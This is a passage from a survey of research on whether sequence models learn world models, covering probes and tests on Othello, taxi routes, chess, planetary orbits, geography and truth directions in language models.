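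"Heuristic" seems the wrong word for these neurons. A move is legal exactly when at least one of its patterns is on the board, so a full set of 1,036 detectors would test legality exactly, even on unreachable boards. But the rule about A4 is only usually right. A network that relies on such rules to work out the board could get the board wrong when several of them fail together in an unusual game.

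Commenters on Lin and colleagues' post doubted that a compact procedure inside a network would look any different from a long series of local checks. A program that loops over the board also performs such a series, and if a network performs the checks all at once, the loop is no longer visible. Another comment was that a transformer can't keep one board and update it after each move, as a person would. At move 30, an early layer can use only what the layers before it computed for moves 1 to 29, but the finished board for move 29 appears only in later layers. The network therefore has to work with partly computed boards.

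These replies are persuasive about the form of the computation, but they don't settle whether it is exact, which matters more for unfamiliar games. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the network may also contain a compact algorithm, and that it is much larger than the task seems to need, so it has plenty of capacity for special rules.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to describe every neuron with a decision tree of at most four questions about the board and the last move. The trees worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. The researchers then switched off the neurons for one pattern. Excluding squares near the centre, the probability of the matching move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore seem to do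 what the trees describe, but the network usually has other ways to reach the same answer.

The rest of layer 5 may work in a more distributed way, or it may follow rules that take more than four questions to express. Singh and colleagues also cite Maar's *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025) for circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't fit the local-rules account.

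Nanda and colleagues found signs that the network has a second way to find legal moves late in the game. From about move 30, the correct legal moves sometimes appear at an earlier layer than the correct board, and this becomes more common as the game goes on. The pattern persisted when they checked only the discs that make each move legal. But editing the board after move 30 left 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without the edit, so the network still uses the board. Perhaps it makes a first guess from simple cues, since many empty squares are legal moves late in the game, and then refines that guess using the board.

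The network makes mistakes that an exact program wouldn't. Cao and colleagues had it generate 1,000 games by sampling from its own probabilities, and 115 of them contained an illegal move, which is about one illegal move in every 500. They also report that the probability of an illegal move rises to 7.1% by move 58, but their appendix describes this figure as cumulative over a game, so it would rise even if every move were equally likely to be illegal. Nanda and colleagues' probes become less accurate towards the end of the game, which is better evidence that the network has more trouble then. Lin and colleagues suggest that the mistakes could be rare cases that the local rules handle badly, but they had not yet examined them.

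### Other games and other networks

Chawla and colleagues tested whether the board encoding carries over to other rules, which it might not if it were just a by-product of standard Othello's move statistics. They trained each network on standard Othello and one variant at once. In one variant, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line flip. In another, called DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and a player may move next to any disc of their own. Using a probe trained on standard Othello, they could edit the network's encoding of the board in either variant almost as effectively as with the variant's own probe. The network apparently uses one encoding for both games and adds a separate signal for where the rules disagree.

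Iago, the version with scrambled square names, gave a similar result. The probe directions for Iago and standard Othello looked unrelated before rotation, with a cosine similarity of about 0.03. Rotating one set to match the other raised the similarity to 0.98. The same procedure gave 0.68 with shuffled probes, so the baseline for comparison is 0.68 rather than zero. This network had trained on both sets of names, unlike ESM-2 in the test with renamed amino acids.

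Chawla and colleagues' networks all had the same architecture, but Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models to predict Othello moves: GPT-2, T5, BART, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They conclude that all seven learn the layout of the board, and report that the models' board features are highly similar. They also report up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding". This measure aligns the models' representations with each other without using board labels, so it doesn't test whether the activations match the real board.

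Such high agreement is weak evidence that the models represent the board. Two models could agree because both encode the list of moves, or because both learned the same misleading regularities. The study better supports the narrower claim that quite different architectures learn similar features from Othello games.

Chawla and colleagues also tested the shared encoding on move lists that are legal in both standard Othello and DelFlank. Random DelFlank games almost never produce long lists of this kind, because they soon include a move that Othello forbids. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, about 19,500 would still be legal in Othello at move 5, 19 at move 10, and at most about one after move 12. On longer lists legal in both games, the DelFlank probe got only about 67% of squares right, although it was highly accurate on ordinary DelFlank games. The Othello probe got about 99% right on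 the same lists.

Even 67% accuracy may not mean much, because at least 47 of the 64 squares are still empty after 13 moves, and a probe could score well early in the game by always predicting "empty". Failing to compute this board hardly hurts the network's performance in training, because the training data rarely required it. But the network retains some ability to compute the board. When the researchers pushed the activations in layer 2 towards DelFlank, the probe's accuracy at layer 5 rose from 67.1% to 77.4%, and the network gave more probability to moves that are legal in DelFlank. They did not report a new probe trained on these move lists, so the activations may still encode some of the missing board in another form.

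## Testing whether a recovered world model guides behaviour

Othello-GPT encodes the board and uses that encoding to choose moves, but it still makes some illegal ones. Another kind of test checks whether a network's outputs over whole sequences fit a single consistent set of states and rules, without examining its activations.

### Why legal next moves prove little

Imagine a street that runs from west to east through four junctions, A, B, C and D. A taxi moves one junction east (E) or west (W) at a time, and it can't leave the street. This map is a deterministic finite automaton, meaning a finite set of states, a finite set of symbols, and a rule that gives the next state for each state and symbol:

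| Junction | After E | After W |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | Illegal |
| B | C | A |
| C | D | B |
| D | Illegal | C |

The training data for a sequence model of this street would include each route's starting point and moves, but not the junctions the taxi passes. The usual test checks whether the model's most probable next move is legal. A model that always predicts E fails this test only at D. On a street with 1,000 junctions, it would pass at 999 of them with no information about where the taxi is.

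*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example based on Connect-4, in which players drop discs into seven columns. If the board has 1,000 rows and play continues until it is full, a model that ignores all earlier moves still predicts a legal move for more than 99% of boards.

They also prove that a model allows exactly the legal sequences if, after every legal sequence, it allows every legal next move and no others. But a model can get nearly every next move right without having a nearly right map. B and C both allow E and W, so no single move distinguishes them. The two moves EE do, because they lead to D from B but run off the end of the street from C. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about automata, implies that any two states that aren't interchangeable can be distinguished by some sequence of moves, but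 that sequence can be long.

### Two tests on whole routes

Vafa and colleagues use two tests, called compression and distinction. The compression test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same state, and the distinction test checks whether it allows different continuations after two routes that reach different states. A neural network gives every move some probability, so they count a continuation as allowed if each of its moves has a probability above 1%.

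Let $L(q)$ be the set of continuations that are legal from state $q$, and $L^m(s)$ the set that model $m$ allows after route $s$. The boundary $\partial(q_1,q_2)$ contains the sequences that are legal from $q_1$ but become illegal from $q_2$ at their last move. For B against C, with at most four moves, it is {EE, EWEE, WEEE}. The model's boundary $\partial^m(s_1,s_2)$ has the same definition, with "allowed by the model" in place of "legal". The scores are

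$$\text{precision}=\frac{|\partial^m(s_1,s_2)\cap(L(q_1)\setminus L(q_2))|}{|\partial^m(s_1,s_2)|},\qquad
\text{recall}=\frac{|\partial(q_1,q_2)\cap(L^m(s_1)\setminus L^m(s_2))|}{|\partial(q_1,q_2)|}$$

Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the model makes. In the compression test, both routes reach the same state, so any distinction the model makes between them is an error. The score is 1 if the model makes no distinctions, meaning its boundary is empty, and 0 otherwise.

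One wrong model of the street allows both E and W after every route. Another, the shuttle, keeps going in the same direction and turns back only at A and D. The compression test compares two routes to B, E from A and WW from D. The shuttle allows only E after the first route and only W after the second, so it scores 0. The distinction test starts from A and compares the route E, which reaches B, with EE, which reaches C. The shuttle then allows EE from B but not from C, which is correct but only one of the three distinctions in the true boundary.

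| Model | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True map | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always allows both moves | 1 | Undefined (no boundary) | 0 |
| Shuttle | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

The shuttle never makes an illegal move, and it has to track its position to turn back at the right point. It fails the compression test because it rules out some legal moves. A low score can therefore come from patterns in the training routes as well as from a wrong map.

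### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to a map of Manhattan with 4,580 junctions and 9,846 street segments. They trained transformers from scratch on each of three sets of sequences. Each sequence gave an origin, a destination, and a list of moves, each in one of eight compass directions. The first set contained shortest paths between places where real taxi rides began and ended. The second contained shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths, which imitate traffic, and the third contained random walks.

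| Training routes | Number of routes | Correct location from a linear probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

By the usual measures, all three networks had learned the city's layout. The next move each network rated most likely was legal nearly 100% of the time. For new pairs of origins and destinations, 97% of the routes from the shortest-path network were true shortest paths.

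The low scores for shortest paths are partly expected because, like the shuttle, a perfect predictor of shortest paths would give almost no probability to legal moves that waste time. This doesn't explain the random-walk network's compression score of 0.50, but that score is less bad than it sounds. The test samples 30 continuations after one route and fails the pair of routes if any move in any continuation has a probability of 1% or less after the other route. If each continuation had an independent 2.3% chance of failing, half of all pairs would fail. When Vafa and colleagues checked only one move ahead, the same network scored 100%.

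Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Their program kept the real junctions and added real streets wherever a route was legal. At an illegal move, it added whichever false street let the route continue longest. The random-walk network's map included streets labelled northwest that headed east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The resulting map looked much closer to Manhattan, so they concluded that the network did not simply have the right map and make occasional mistakes. However, the control only imitates isolated errors. A network with a perfect map could also lose track of its position, which would cause a different kind of error and could also produce a strange map.

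Finally, they forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen move with a random legal one. They always left a way to reach the destination. The table shows the share of valid routes:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
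| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

When the replacement was the legal move that the network considered least likely, the random-walk network's share at 75% fell to 0.51.

Shortest paths in the training data averaged about 38 moves. At a detour rate of 1%, about 32% of routes that long would contain a detour. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, so a single detour seems enough to make almost any route invalid. After a detour, the route so far is usually no longer the start of a shortest path, so it lies outside the support of the training data.

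### A good map and a lost taxi

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's activations and reached a different conclusion. They averaged the activations at each junction into one vector, then identified the taxi's position by finding the vector closest to the current activation. At layer 18 of 48, this method was correct at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of junctions.

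Researchers tested whether the network uses the taxi position encoded in its activations. They placed the taxi one move from its destination, then edited the activations to encode a different junction, from which the destination was also one move away but in another direction. In 200 tests, the network produced the correct move for the new position 93% of the time. It never did so without the edit, and did so 8% of the time when the edit used random junctions. Probes also predicted which junction each legal move would lead to, with 89.2% accuracy when starting from junctions excluded from the probes' training.

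The network uses a separate signal for the direction of the destination to help it navigate. With this signal removed, over 99% of its moves were still legal, but it reached only 23% of distant destinations, down from 94%. Legal moves and successful navigation therefore depend partly on different information, so a single behavioural score can't show which information is missing.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal moves to superposition. The network has vectors for more than 4,500 junctions, but 90% of their variation lies in 244 dimensions, so many of the vectors overlap. When the signal for the true position weakens, the vector for another junction can become more active. The network may then make a move that is legal at that junction but not where the taxi is.

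In the routes behind the map drawing, 57.4% of the illegal moves occurred when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go, a situation that training rarely covered. Such states made up 5.4% of the states in those routes and 0.1% of ordinary states. Forced detours also push the taxi far from its destination late in a ride.

These results also change what the compression score means. In all 146 pairs of routes, the activations at the end of both routes identified the correct shared junction, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. Beckmann and colleagues then changed only the destination for fixed pairs of routes. The score was 0.983 when the destination was one to four moves away, but 0.167 when it was more than 60 moves away. Most of these failures must therefore arise during the long continuations, since the network starts them from the correct junction.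 *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) avoids long continuations by measuring how much the sets of active neurons overlap after two prompts that lead to the same state.

Finally, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the true position after every move. The share of rides with an illegal move fell from 8.5% to 2.7%, success under detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression rose from 0.524 to 0.691. Losing track of position therefore seems to explain most of the illegal moves in ordinary rides, but strengthening the signal removed only about a quarter of the detour failures. The network's map is much better than the drawing suggests, but the network doesn't use it reliably enough to handle frequent detours.

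### What variety in the training data adds

Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast between the two original Othello networks. The one trained on synthetic random games scored 0.98 for compression and 1.00 for distinction recall. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27. When random legal moves replaced 10% of each network's own choices, the synthetic-game network kept 97% of its games legal, compared with 5% for the championship network. Replacing even 1% of the championship network's choices reduced its share of legal games from 100% to 66%.

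Random games and walks visit many states that purposeful ones avoid, and they reach the same state in many different ways. They also include moves that are legal but not sensible. Championship players almost never make terrible legal moves, so a network can predict championship games well without distinguishing those moves from illegal ones.

The comparisons don't isolate variety, however, because the random datasets were also much larger. The taxi results are more informative on this point than the Othello ones. The network trained on noisy shortest paths was larger than the one trained on ordinary shortest paths and had more than ten times as many paths to learn from, but it handled detours no better. Beckmann and colleagues also tested a smaller random-walk network, with roughly as many parameters as the ordinary shortest-path network. It succeeded on 77.5% of rides with forced detours,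 while the shortest-path network succeeded on 0%.

The networks trained on shortest paths also seem to have worse maps. Using the average vectors, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of junctions in the ordinary shortest-path network and 17.1% in the noisy one. But Vafa and colleagues had used trained probes to identify the correct location more than 90% of the time in both. The information may be present in a form that average vectors miss, so these networks' maps could be better than the low percentages suggest.

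### Searching for illegal moves in chess

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks on six sets of chess games. Three sets contained 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random games. The other three contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games played by the chess program Stockfish, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Networks trained on the larger sets chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time in test games.

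The researchers then had each network play black against five programs that always made legal moves. They began with 1,000 openings from the network's own training set and counted how many games led to an illegal move. For the Lichess network, they also started games from random openings absent from its training data. The table covers two networks trained by ordinary next-token prediction:

| How white chooses its move | 10 million random games | Lichess, familiar openings | Lichess, after 60 random moves |
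|---|---|---|---|
| To make an illegal reply as tempting as possible | 0.972 | About 0.39 | 0.864 |
| To increase the error in the probed board | 0.541 | About 0.06 | 0.245 |
| The legal move the network considers least likely | 0.516 | About 0.07 | 0.374 |
| At random | 0.673 | 0.107 | 0.495 |
| The legal move the network considers most likely | 0.172 | 0.287 | 0.351 |

None of the 24 networks was sound. Even those with test accuracy above 99.7% made an illegal move after some legal sequence. Vafa and colleagues had used the least-likely-move rule for their detours, but it was often no better than random play at causing illegal moves, so passing a detour test is weak evidence that a network is sound.

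The Lichess network looks much safer than the one trained on random games, which seems to contradict the Othello and taxi results. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that it tends to steer play back towards familiar positions, because it predicts moves that are sensible as well as legal. The higher failure rates after random openings support this. Even so, when white played randomly, the Lichess network failed less often after 60 random moves than the other network did from familiar openings. So random training data isn't always better, at least by this measure.

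But the measure counts failures per game, not per move. A network that plays well may quickly checkmate an opponent that moves at random, which leaves the network few chances to make an illegal move. That could explain why the Lichess network failed more often when its opponent played the network's own top-ranked moves than when its opponent played random ones.

Some networks learned to spread their probability evenly over all legal moves instead of predicting the move actually played. Many of these failed suddenly after about 150 moves, the length of the longest games in training. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks don't use an abstract board that is independent of game length. A simpler possible cause is that GPT-2-style networks learn a separate vector for each position in the sequence, and training never adjusts the vectors for positions beyond that length. Those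 vectors could disrupt a network that had tracked the board well until then.

### An attack on the probed board

A linear probe reads the position from the network's last layer. To test whether this decoded board guides the network's moves, the attacking program plays white and chooses the legal move that makes the probe's error largest. If the network relied on this board, errors in it should lead to illegal moves. But the attack did worse than random play against both networks in the table, and it caused an illegal move in only about 6% of the Lichess network's games from familiar openings.

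When the attack succeeded, a misread board was rarely the reason. Balogh and Jelasity checked whether each illegal move would have been legal on the board that the probe showed. This was true of only 14% of the illegal moves by the network trained on 10 million random games, and 19% of those by the Lichess network. The other moves were illegal on the probe's board too. Training a network to predict the board alongside the next move hardly helped. Against the most effective attack, the network trained on 10 million random games had a failure rate of 0.976 with this extra training and 0.972 without it.

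Balogh and Jelasity also compared the direction in which the activations would have to change to improve the probe's answer with the direction that would improve the next-move prediction. They found that the two directions were almost perpendicular and concluded that the tasks use independent parts of the representation.

This is good evidence against treating an accurate probe as an explanation of behaviour, but the networks could still use an encoded board to choose moves. The probe reads the last layer, where a network may have already turned the board into a move. The successful Othello edits began in earlier layers. Directions that are perpendicular in the last layer could still depend on the same board in the middle of the network.

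The attack may also have barely distorted the model's internal board. White picks the move that causes the largest available error, but that error could still be small or affect a piece irrelevant to the next move. A more direct test would be to edit the board representation in the model's middle layers, as researchers did for Othello.

### From orbits to forces

A world model should also help with new tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test this by fine-tuning a trained network on a small amount of data for a new task, then examining its answers on other inputs. They call this an inductive-bias probe because it measures which functions a network tends to learn from limited data. An ordinary probe examines the network's activations instead.

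On the four-junction street, a researcher could give each junction a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on a few labelled routes. If the network has learned the map, it should give the same answer for all routes that reach B. Across many random labellings, its answers for B and C should also often differ. With $\hat y(s)$ for the network's answer after route $s$ and $q(s)$ for the junction reached, the two measures are based on

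$$R=P\bigl(\hat y(s)=\hat y(s')\mid q(s)=q(s')\bigr),\qquad D=1-P\bigl(\hat y(s)=\hat y(s')\mid q(s)\ne q(s')\bigr)$$

In the reported scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

Vafa and colleagues tested models on a street much like this one, with five positions and an extra symbol for staying put. A transformer scored 0.48 on $R$ and 0.68 on $D$. An LSTM, an older kind of network that carries a running state from one symbol to the next, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, training a transformer on games left its $R$ almost unchanged at 0.70 but lowered its $D$ from 0.84 to 0.62.

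One reason seems to be that the networks group states by their legal next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned Mamba, another kind of network, to write out the Othello board, it often produced a wrong board that still had exactly the right legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the taxi network, where 91% of junction vectors were closest to the average for junctions with the same legal moves. This grouping helps with taxi routes, because a network that confuses two such junctions often still makes a legal move. It is less useful for a new task such as counting discs, which depends on details that don't affect the next move.

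The best-known test in the paper uses planetary orbits. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, recording positions at regular intervals. On new systems, its predictions of the next position had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

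$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. For our own solar system, they gave the network 1% of the true forces, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

In a larger test, Vafa and colleagues applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, to the transformer's force predictions for five samples of solar systems. It returned a different formula for each sample, such as $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ and $F\propto\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave the correct law for every sample. They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it uses a different law for each sample.

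The test clearly shows that the network didn't adapt to forces in a Newtonian way. The five formulas are weaker evidence that it learned five laws, because symbolic regression returns some formula even when the predictions follow no simple rule.

Force may also be an unfair target. A planet's acceleration is $Gm_{\text{sun}}/r^2$, which doesn't depend on its own mass, so a heavy planet and a light one can follow almost the same orbit even though the forces on them differ greatly. Even a network that had learned Newton's law perfectly would have difficulty inferring the force from positions alone, unless the fine-tuning data revealed the planet's mass. The comparison model avoided this problem because it received the masses directly. Force per unit of planetary mass would be a better target.

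### Training choices that recover the law

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem with mass by fixing the strength of the sun's gravity, so that the force depends only on the planet's position. They looked for training choices that would make this force readable from the activations.

The first problem was how the original orbit network received positions. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token with a random starting vector. Neighbouring bins therefore started out no more closely related than distant ones, and the network had to learn their order from data. A linear probe on the trained token vectors recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Later layers may reconstruct position more accurately, as the network's excellent predictions suggest.

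Using fewer bins helped a lot. In small experiments on a wave in one dimension, with $V$ bins and $D$ training tokens, Liu and colleagues fitted the error in this map as

$$1-R^2\approx0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

Doubling the number of bins therefore multiplies the error by about 2.5, while doubling the data cuts it by slightly more than half.

Another option is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked worse. Liu and colleagues attributed the problem to small errors that build up when a network uses its own predictions as input, sometimes until the forecast has the planet falling into the sun. They added random noise to the earlier positions during training, which taught the network to recover from such errors. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better forecasts than bins at every amount of data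 they tested.

That still didn't produce Newton's law. The deciding factor was how many earlier positions the network could see. Suppose it sees only the last two, $\vec r_{i-1}$ and $\vec r_i$. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$\vec r_{i+1}\approx2\vec r_i-\vec r_{i-1}+\vec a_i\,\Delta t^2$$

where $\vec a_i$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, so the network needs the acceleration to bend the path correctly. With 100 positions it has an alternative, because it can work out the shape of the whole ellipse and continue along it, much as Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them.

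The probe results were consistent with this reasoning. Linear probes recovered the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 from a network that saw two positions, and about 0.9 from one that saw 100. The pattern reversed for properties of the ellipse, such as the lengths of its axes, where the $R^2$ was about 0.9 with two positions and 0.998 with 100.

An ellipse correctly describes these orbits, and the network with the longer context also made more accurate forecasts. As with the black and white labels in Othello, a researcher who probed only for Newton's variables would miss much of what this network had learned.

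Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would do better in situations unlike its training data. Their evidence comes from probes on simulated ellipses, so it doesn't establish this, or even that the network uses the force the probe finds. A planet orbiting two stars would be a useful test because its path isn't a simple ellipse. A network that had learned to add up gravitational pulls could in principle predict that path, while one that continues ellipses could not. But the force-based network was trained on orbits around only one sun, so it may have learned a fixed pull towards the centre of the map, which would also fail on this test.

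## Facts and truth in language models under a change of data

Text rarely gives a city's coordinates, so a language model that encodes where Lyon is must have learned it from indirect evidence, such as news stories that mention Lyon and Grenoble together. Places and dates are still convenient to test, because researchers can look up the right answers in an atlas or encyclopedia. Truth is a harder case, because text also contains false statements and seldom marks them as false.

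### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran about 187,000 names of places, people and works, along with news headlines, through Llama-2, a family of open language models from Meta. They saved the activations at the last token of each name and fitted a linear regression to the latitude and longitude, or to the date. They also refitted the probe with a whole block missing from its training data, such as one country or one century, and tested it on that block. The table shows the results for the model with 70 billion parameters:

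| Target | $R^2$ | Missing block | Error with the block in training | Error with the block missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.911 | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the United States | 0.864 | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 0.835 | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.885 | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
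| Date of news headlines | 0.746 | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The probe predicts a position for each place. The error for a place is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own predicted position is, so random guessing gives an average error of 0.5.

Gurnee and Tegmark held out blocks because a probe could succeed without any map in the model. Suppose the activations record only which country a place is in, with a direction $v_c$ for each country such that $v_c^\top h$ is 1 for places in country $c$ and 0 elsewhere. A linear probe can then compute

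$$\hat y(h)=\sum_c \text{lat}_c\,(v_c^\top h)$$

where $\text{lat}_c$ is the country's average latitude. This puts every French town at the centre of France, which is good enough for a high $R^2$. But the probe learned the latitudes from its labels, and the model supplied only a list of countries. If the probe never sees a French town in training, it has no value for France and should fail there.

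The probe did worse on countries missing from its training data, but still much better than chance. It tended to place a missing country in the right direction from the others, but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real map, because the model could also store larger regions, such as "western Europe", that cross national borders. The small increases in error for dates are less impressive than they look, since a missing century usually lies between two that the probe has seen.

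Later work makes the map look less surprising. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) recovers coordinates and dates from static word vectors, which give a word the same list of numbers in every sentence. The strength of a place name's association with a single ordinary word can correlate with the place's latitude or longitude, with a coefficient of up to 0.45. Removing the directions of country names hurt the probe more than removing those of comparable random words, so the worry about countries was reasonable.

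*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains where such maps could come from. Its main assumption is that how often two place names, or two dates, appear together depends mostly on the distance between them. For the twelve months, let $M_{ij}$ measure how often months $i$ and $j$ appear together. If $M_{ij}$ depends only on how far apart the months are in the yearly cycle, then the wave $v_i=\cos(2\pi i/12)$ satisfies $Mv=\lambda v$ for some number $\lambda$, and so does the matching sine wave. Word-vector methods keep the strongest such patterns, which include these two waves if nearby months appear together more often. Together, the two waves arrange the months in a circle. Places and years give similar waves, and a linear probe can add several of them to approximate a straight scale.

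Distances between places affect which place names appear together, so a model that captures this pattern has recovered something about those distances. But if static word vectors already contain a rough map, finding one in a large network is little evidence that the network computes anything elaborate about geography. The choice of regression target also matters, because a regression on longitude treats 179° east and 179° west as opposite extremes, although they are only two degrees apart. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) examines whether embedding models capture the way longitude wraps around.

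There is only a little evidence that language models use the information. Gurnee and Tegmark fixed the activation of one neuron that tracks release dates in the smallest Llama-2 model, which changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book.

Models trained directly on geometry give a clearer result. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) trains models on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, then fine-tunes them to add 100 invented cities. Some of the tasks made it harder for the models to fit the new cities into their map. In a similar setting, *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) adds each city's true coordinates to the activations, which raises generalisation after fine-tuning from 0.17 to 0.90. Shuffled coordinates, which still mark each city consistently, leave it at 0.17. The correct geometry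 therefore improved generalisation, at least when a researcher supplied it.

### A direction for truth

To look for truth, researchers collect statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", run them through a model and save the activations. The simplest probe takes the average activation for true statements and subtracts the average for false ones:

$$d=\bar h_{\text{true}}-\bar h_{\text{false}}$$

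It then scores a new statement by $d^\top h$. Logistic regression finds a direction slightly differently. The usual measure is again AUROC (or AUC), which here is the chance that a true statement scores higher than a false one.

A probe that detects familiar pairs of words would score just as well on statements about cities as one that detects truth, because "Paris" and "France" appear together more often than "Paris" and "Japan". A high score on these statements therefore doesn't show that the probe's direction represents truth. Testing on other topics and wordings can help distinguish truth from familiarity. "Paris is not in France" keeps the familiar pair but is false, and a statement about arithmetic may contain no such pair.

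Results on whether truth directions transfer to new data have been mixed, and some failures may depend on which layer researchers examine. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that these directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks and in later layers for reasoning tasks. Instructing the model to judge whether a statement is correct also changed the directions and how well they transferred.

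### Making statements less familiar

A probe may fail on new wordings only because it learned the wrong direction. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, a study from Meta and the University of Zurich, therefore trained new probes on the altered statements as well as testing on them. These new probes provide the last score in the three-way probe test.

They used four datasets. True-False contains short factual statements, while the others (MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA) contain questions, which they paired with right and wrong answers. They then altered the text in five ways:

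- one to five typing errors at random positions
- stray punctuation, from every 25 characters down to every 5
- the word order of Yoda in *Star Wars*, as in "Much to learn, you still have"
- machine translation into French and Spanish
- negation, with the true and false labels swapped to match

To measure how unfamiliar a statement was to a model, they used perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}(u)=\exp\Bigl(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P_\theta(u_i\mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\Bigr)$$

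A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The OLMo models' training data is public, so Haller and colleagues could check perplexity against how often the statements' six-token sequences occurred in that data. The correlation was −0.69, so more familiar wording tended to have lower perplexity.

The experiments covered ten models from the Llama, OLMo, OLMo 2 and Gemma families and used three readouts: a linear probe, a probe with three hidden layers, and P(True), which prompts the model to judge whether a statement is correct and compares the probabilities of the two answers. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, all three readouts had an AUC of at least 0.96 on the original True-False statements, and their AUC fell as perplexity rose.

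Haller and colleagues report the size of the fall as the slope of a line through AUC and average perplexity. On True-False, the slopes for this model were about −0.45 for both probes and −0.64 for P(True). The table gives slopes for the nonlinear probe on a selection of models:

| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
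| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 |

The slopes are hard to compare between models. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor is a correlation and can't be below −1. Some slopes may be steep because perplexity varied less. If AUC drops by 0.2 while perplexity rises from 20 to 60, the slope is half as steep as when perplexity rises from 20 to 40. A large model could therefore look more brittle after the same drop in AUC because typing errors raise its perplexity less. Either the Gemma results are a real exception to the general pattern, or the probes never worked well on those models. The linear probe's slope for Gemma was exactly zero on several datasets,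 as one would expect from a probe that had learned nothing.

### How much of the loss is in the model

These results are stronger evidence of a change inside the model than an ordinary transfer failure would be, because the probes could adapt to the altered text. P(True), which uses the model's own answers, also fell.

However, some of the alterations may have removed information needed to judge whether a statement is true. A single wrong letter can change "Iran" to "Iraq" in "Tehran is the capital of Iran", making it false. Five typing errors in a short sentence could easily change the word that decides whether it is true. Testing people on the altered statements would show how much of the drop also occurs in human readers.

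The probes may also have missed information that had moved to another layer or token. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones, although Poulis and colleagues found that the best layer varies. Haller and colleagues also probed only the last token, which in Yoda's word order may be "have" instead of the word that completes the fact. Gurnee and Tegmark had found that probing a full stop added after a headline predicted dates better than probing the headline's own last token, so the choice of token can matter quite a lot.

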